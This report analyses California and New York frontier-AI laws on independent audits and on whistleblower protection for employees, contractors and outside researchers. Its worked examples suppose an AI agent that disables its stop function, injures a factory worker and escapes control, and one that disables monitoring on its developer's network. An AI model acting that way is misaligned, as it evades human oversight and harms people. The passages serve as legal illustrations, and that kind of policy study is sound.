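The 2025 version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed defined a "covered audit" as one required by state statute. After legislators deleted the audit requirement from SB 53, that definition would not have applied to frontier developers at all. The enacted definition covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, a voluntary audit of a framework would probably count, and the auditor would then have to register.

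SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary tier in which organisations can apply to become state-credentialed Independent Verification Organizations. In 2026, the California Assembly considered a version of the bill that would require a state agency to publish an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. That version also let universities and non-profit organisations act as auditors. An audit against such a standard would examine the system itself as well as the company's paperwork, making it closer to the evaluations the working group had in mind.

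Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit. Mondaq reports that, under one of the two laws, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI. Few companies will pay for an audit if the reduction is too small. If it is too large, they will look for the most lenient auditor they can find, and a clean report could protect a company whose model later hurts people.

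Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chairs the committee that had put an audit requirement into SB 53. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," she said when Newsom signed AB 1405, according to CBS News. Her committee had made the same comparison in 2025 to justify requiring audits, which AB 1405 does not do. The new law does address the complaint that California had no reliable auditors and no rules for them. Opponents will find that complaint harder to make if a later legislature wants to revive the requirement.

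The day after signing the two laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports. California will not require an outside audit of a company whose model might help build a biological weapon unless the company also runs such a chatbot.

| Law or draft | Does it compel an audit? | What the auditor examines |
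|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Yes, before use or release, from 2028 | Compliance with the bill |
| SB 1047, later text | Yes, every year from 2026 | Compliance with the bill |
| SB 53, July 2025 amendment | Yes, every year from 2030 | Whether the developer followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear |
| SB 53 as enacted | No | |
| RAISE Act, "A" print | Yes, by the California committee's account | Compliance with the act |
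| June 2025 RAISE text | Probably not | |
| Final RAISE Act | No | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer's safety practices |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No, they regulate auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| California SB 1119 | Yes, for companion chatbot operators | Child safety |

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines in the two auditor laws by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. Their staff could watch tests as they happen instead of reading about them a year later, and might do the work of both evaluators and auditors. Requiring this would almost certainly take a new law, because SB 53 gives no state office the power to send anyone into a developer's premises.

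The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would take precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. If "new" means passed after the federal act, Illinois could keep its audits but California could not restore its own.

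## Reports from employees and contractors

Both states protect an employee from retaliation for telling the authorities that a frontier developer has concealed a critical safety incident. California does so through SB 53 and an older whistleblower law, while New York relies only on an older law because the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York also protects contractors who report such an incident, but California usually does not.

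Both states rely on developers to report their own failures, so often only a developer's staff can reveal that it has not reported one. In the factory accident, only people with access to the developer's logs know that the agent disabled the stop function, which makes the workplace injury a possible loss of control. If an agent disables monitoring on the developer's own network, the incident may go unnoticed outside the company.

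Because incident reports are confidential, employees may be unable to check whether their company has filed one. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, suggests that this gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident. Otherwise, worried employees may go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

### The working group's two suggestions

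Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that protections for AI workers might also cover good-faith reports of risk. New AI risks may not involve breaking any existing rule, so without this protection, an employee who noticed one might have to choose between staying silent and risking her job.

The group also discussed whether to protect contractors. They thought this could lead more people to report concerns but could also let more people disclose a company's secrets under legal protection. They left the choice to lawmakers.

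### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. According to the full text in AGORA, the chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI points out that a court could limit it to the safety team or extend it to anyone who helps keep a model's weights secure. The broader reading has some support because the Labor Code chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a theft of weights even if it causes only property damage. This wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not add to what developers must report.

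Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager, including employees SB 53 doesn't cover. Failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, so a salesperson who learned of a concealed incident would be protected if they reported it. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters most when an employee reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law.

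### What the employee must believe

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting. The employee does not have to be right, and under the first ground does not have to wait until someone is hurt.

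The first ground follows the working group's suggestion about reports of risk, but only for dangers that count as a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and worries that employees who cannot calculate the likely harm will say nothing.

The second ground depends on SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so events that developers need not report are also harder for employees to report safely. Suppose an OpenAI employee had told the state about the Hugging Face breach before the company announced it. Cal OES later concluded that the breach did not require a report, so OpenAI could have argued that there was no violation to reveal. The employee would have had to show that she reasonably believed there was a violation of SB 53 or of another law, such as one against hacking.

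### Where an employee can report

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

Cal OES is not on this list, although it receives the developers' own reports. The omission makes little difference for a concealed incident, because section 1102.5 protects reports of violations to any government agency. But a covered employee who wants to warn of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law should go to the Attorney General instead. LawAI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

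Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

Reports may be hard to keep anonymous if only a small safety team can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made one. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation case if the company identified her.

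### Remedies for retaliation

An employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can block the punishment while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

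It is less certain that a whistleblower can recover damages under SB 53. LawAI says that she can. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over this. SB 53 does not mention damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so an employee who reported a concealed incident could also sue under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Someone who reported a catastrophic danger but no legal violation would have a weaker claim to damages.

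LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident. The cost and publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more.

Many employees of AI companies also have much of their wealth in company shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that people leaving OpenAI stood to lose all their equity unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. SB 53 has no specific rule against companies taking back equity. Its ban on contracts that prevent protected reports would arguably cover an agreement that took away shares for talking to the Attorney General, but not one that penalised public criticism.

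### How contractors lost protection

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press investigation *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protections to covered employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

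It is not publicly known who asked for this change. San Francisco Public Press requested the legislative records and received letters from opponents who objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. The Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with Senator Wiener's office, and his spokesperson said the office could not answer questions about who had been involved.

The removal particularly affects red-teamers, because developers often hire contractors for that work. Section 1102.5 covers only employees, so it does not protect these contractors either. The enacted law also lacks the July draft's ban on contracts that stop paid evaluation firms from warning the authorities. A developer can therefore publish that outside evaluators tested its model while a confidentiality agreement discourages those evaluators from telling the state what they found.

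### The criticism and the replies

Winshell argues that SB 53 gives a misleading impression of broad protection. He compares it with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let them report hazards before anyone is hurt. Two groups that had supported early drafts told him they were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough.

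His criticism about contractors is sound, but he overstates two other points. He writes that SB 53 protects employees only if harm has already occurred or they predict a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI. He appears to confuse the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is a covered employee, with the rule on what covered employees may report. They can report any violation of SB 53's transparency and reporting rules, such as a misleading safety statement, even if nobody has been hurt. He also writes that the working group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but its discussion of the benefits and costs was less definite. Rosenberg's remark is partly justified because the threshold is hard to judge, though the law requires reasonable cause, not proof.

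Wiener did not defend the removal of contractors, telling San Francisco Public Press soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. In November 2025 a reporter asked him whether the law protected employees who raised concerns before harm occurred. "I think it would be before or after," he said, and the law's text supports that reading. He also called protecting reports about unsafe but legal practices "a very bold new step." This protection was new for California's general whistleblower law, but other industries already had similar rules.

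Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended a narrower law. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. His argument would be a good one against protecting leaks to journalists, but it is weaker against protecting a contractor who speaks to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and could have exempted contractors' reports too.

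### New York's missing section

New York's legislators also started with broader protections. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, covered employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could warn the developer or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the developer was obeying the law. A company that retaliated faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to that employee.

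Legislators removed the section, along with the annual audit, between the New York State Senate's first and second amended versions of the bill. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) dates those versions to 3 June and 10 June 2025, and legislators passed the bill on 12 June. The text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 therefore already lacked both provisions, although Cooley attributes their removal to the March 2026 chapter amendment.

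The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, which Davis Polk lists among its main differences from SB 53. However, section 740 of New York's Labor Law still protects workers who report a violation of law, or what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI describes New York's existing protections as broader than California's general whistleblower law because they include contractors and cover reports of danger as well as violations. They can apply even when only one person is at risk of significant harm.

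Section 740 may explain why legislators thought they could drop the RAISE Act's own whistleblower section. The older law covers many more dangers than the deleted text, which applied only to risks of critical harm. The deletion mainly removed the protection for unpaid advisers and the duty to tell staff about their rights under the RAISE Act. New York also has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous internal reporting channel.

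### Three people report the same incident

Suppose the developer in the factory case reads the logs on 2 March 2027, concludes that its agent escaped control, and decides to tell nobody. By April it has missed the reporting deadline in both states. Three people have learned what happened, and each of them reports it to the state:

- a safety engineer on the developer's staff, who saw the logs;
- a freelance red-teamer, whom the developer had hired to test the agent;
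- an unpaid university researcher, who reproduced the fault and spoke to the injured worker.

The table shows whether each has protection from retaliation, assuming that they work in the state where they report.

| Who reports | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Yes, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Yes, under section 740 |
| Contracted red-teamer | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | Yes, under section 740 |
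| Unpaid outside researcher | No | No |

The engineer is in a strong position in California because the developer has broken SB 53 by missing the deadline. Her position would have been weaker if she had reported on 10 March, because the developer would still have had at least a week to file and one broken hand is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. In New York, the 72-hour deadline would already have passed by that date, and section 740 would also cover her warning about the danger to other factory workers. Under section 740, workers should generally try to alert their employer before they go to a public body, unless they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. That exception fits a concealed incident.

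In California, the developer could end the red-teamer's contract and perhaps sue him for breaking a confidentiality agreement. He might argue that he was really an employee, which LawAI considers possible for contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period. If he worked for a testing firm instead, section 1102.5 would probably stop that firm from firing him, but SB 53 would not stop the developer from dropping the firm. He could still use Cal OES's public portal, though officials may choose not to read his report.

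An outside researcher has no job or contract with the developer to lose, but she risks losing her account or being sued over her testing. Neither state gives outside researchers a safe harbor. New York's deleted section would not have helped her, because it covered unpaid advisers only if they were involved in assessing or managing the risk.

Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, so the state's weaker protection for contractors probably affects more red-teamers than New York's stronger rule does. A contractor working in California could send the same report to New York's DFS office, but doing so probably wouldn't be enough for New York's Labor Law to protect him.
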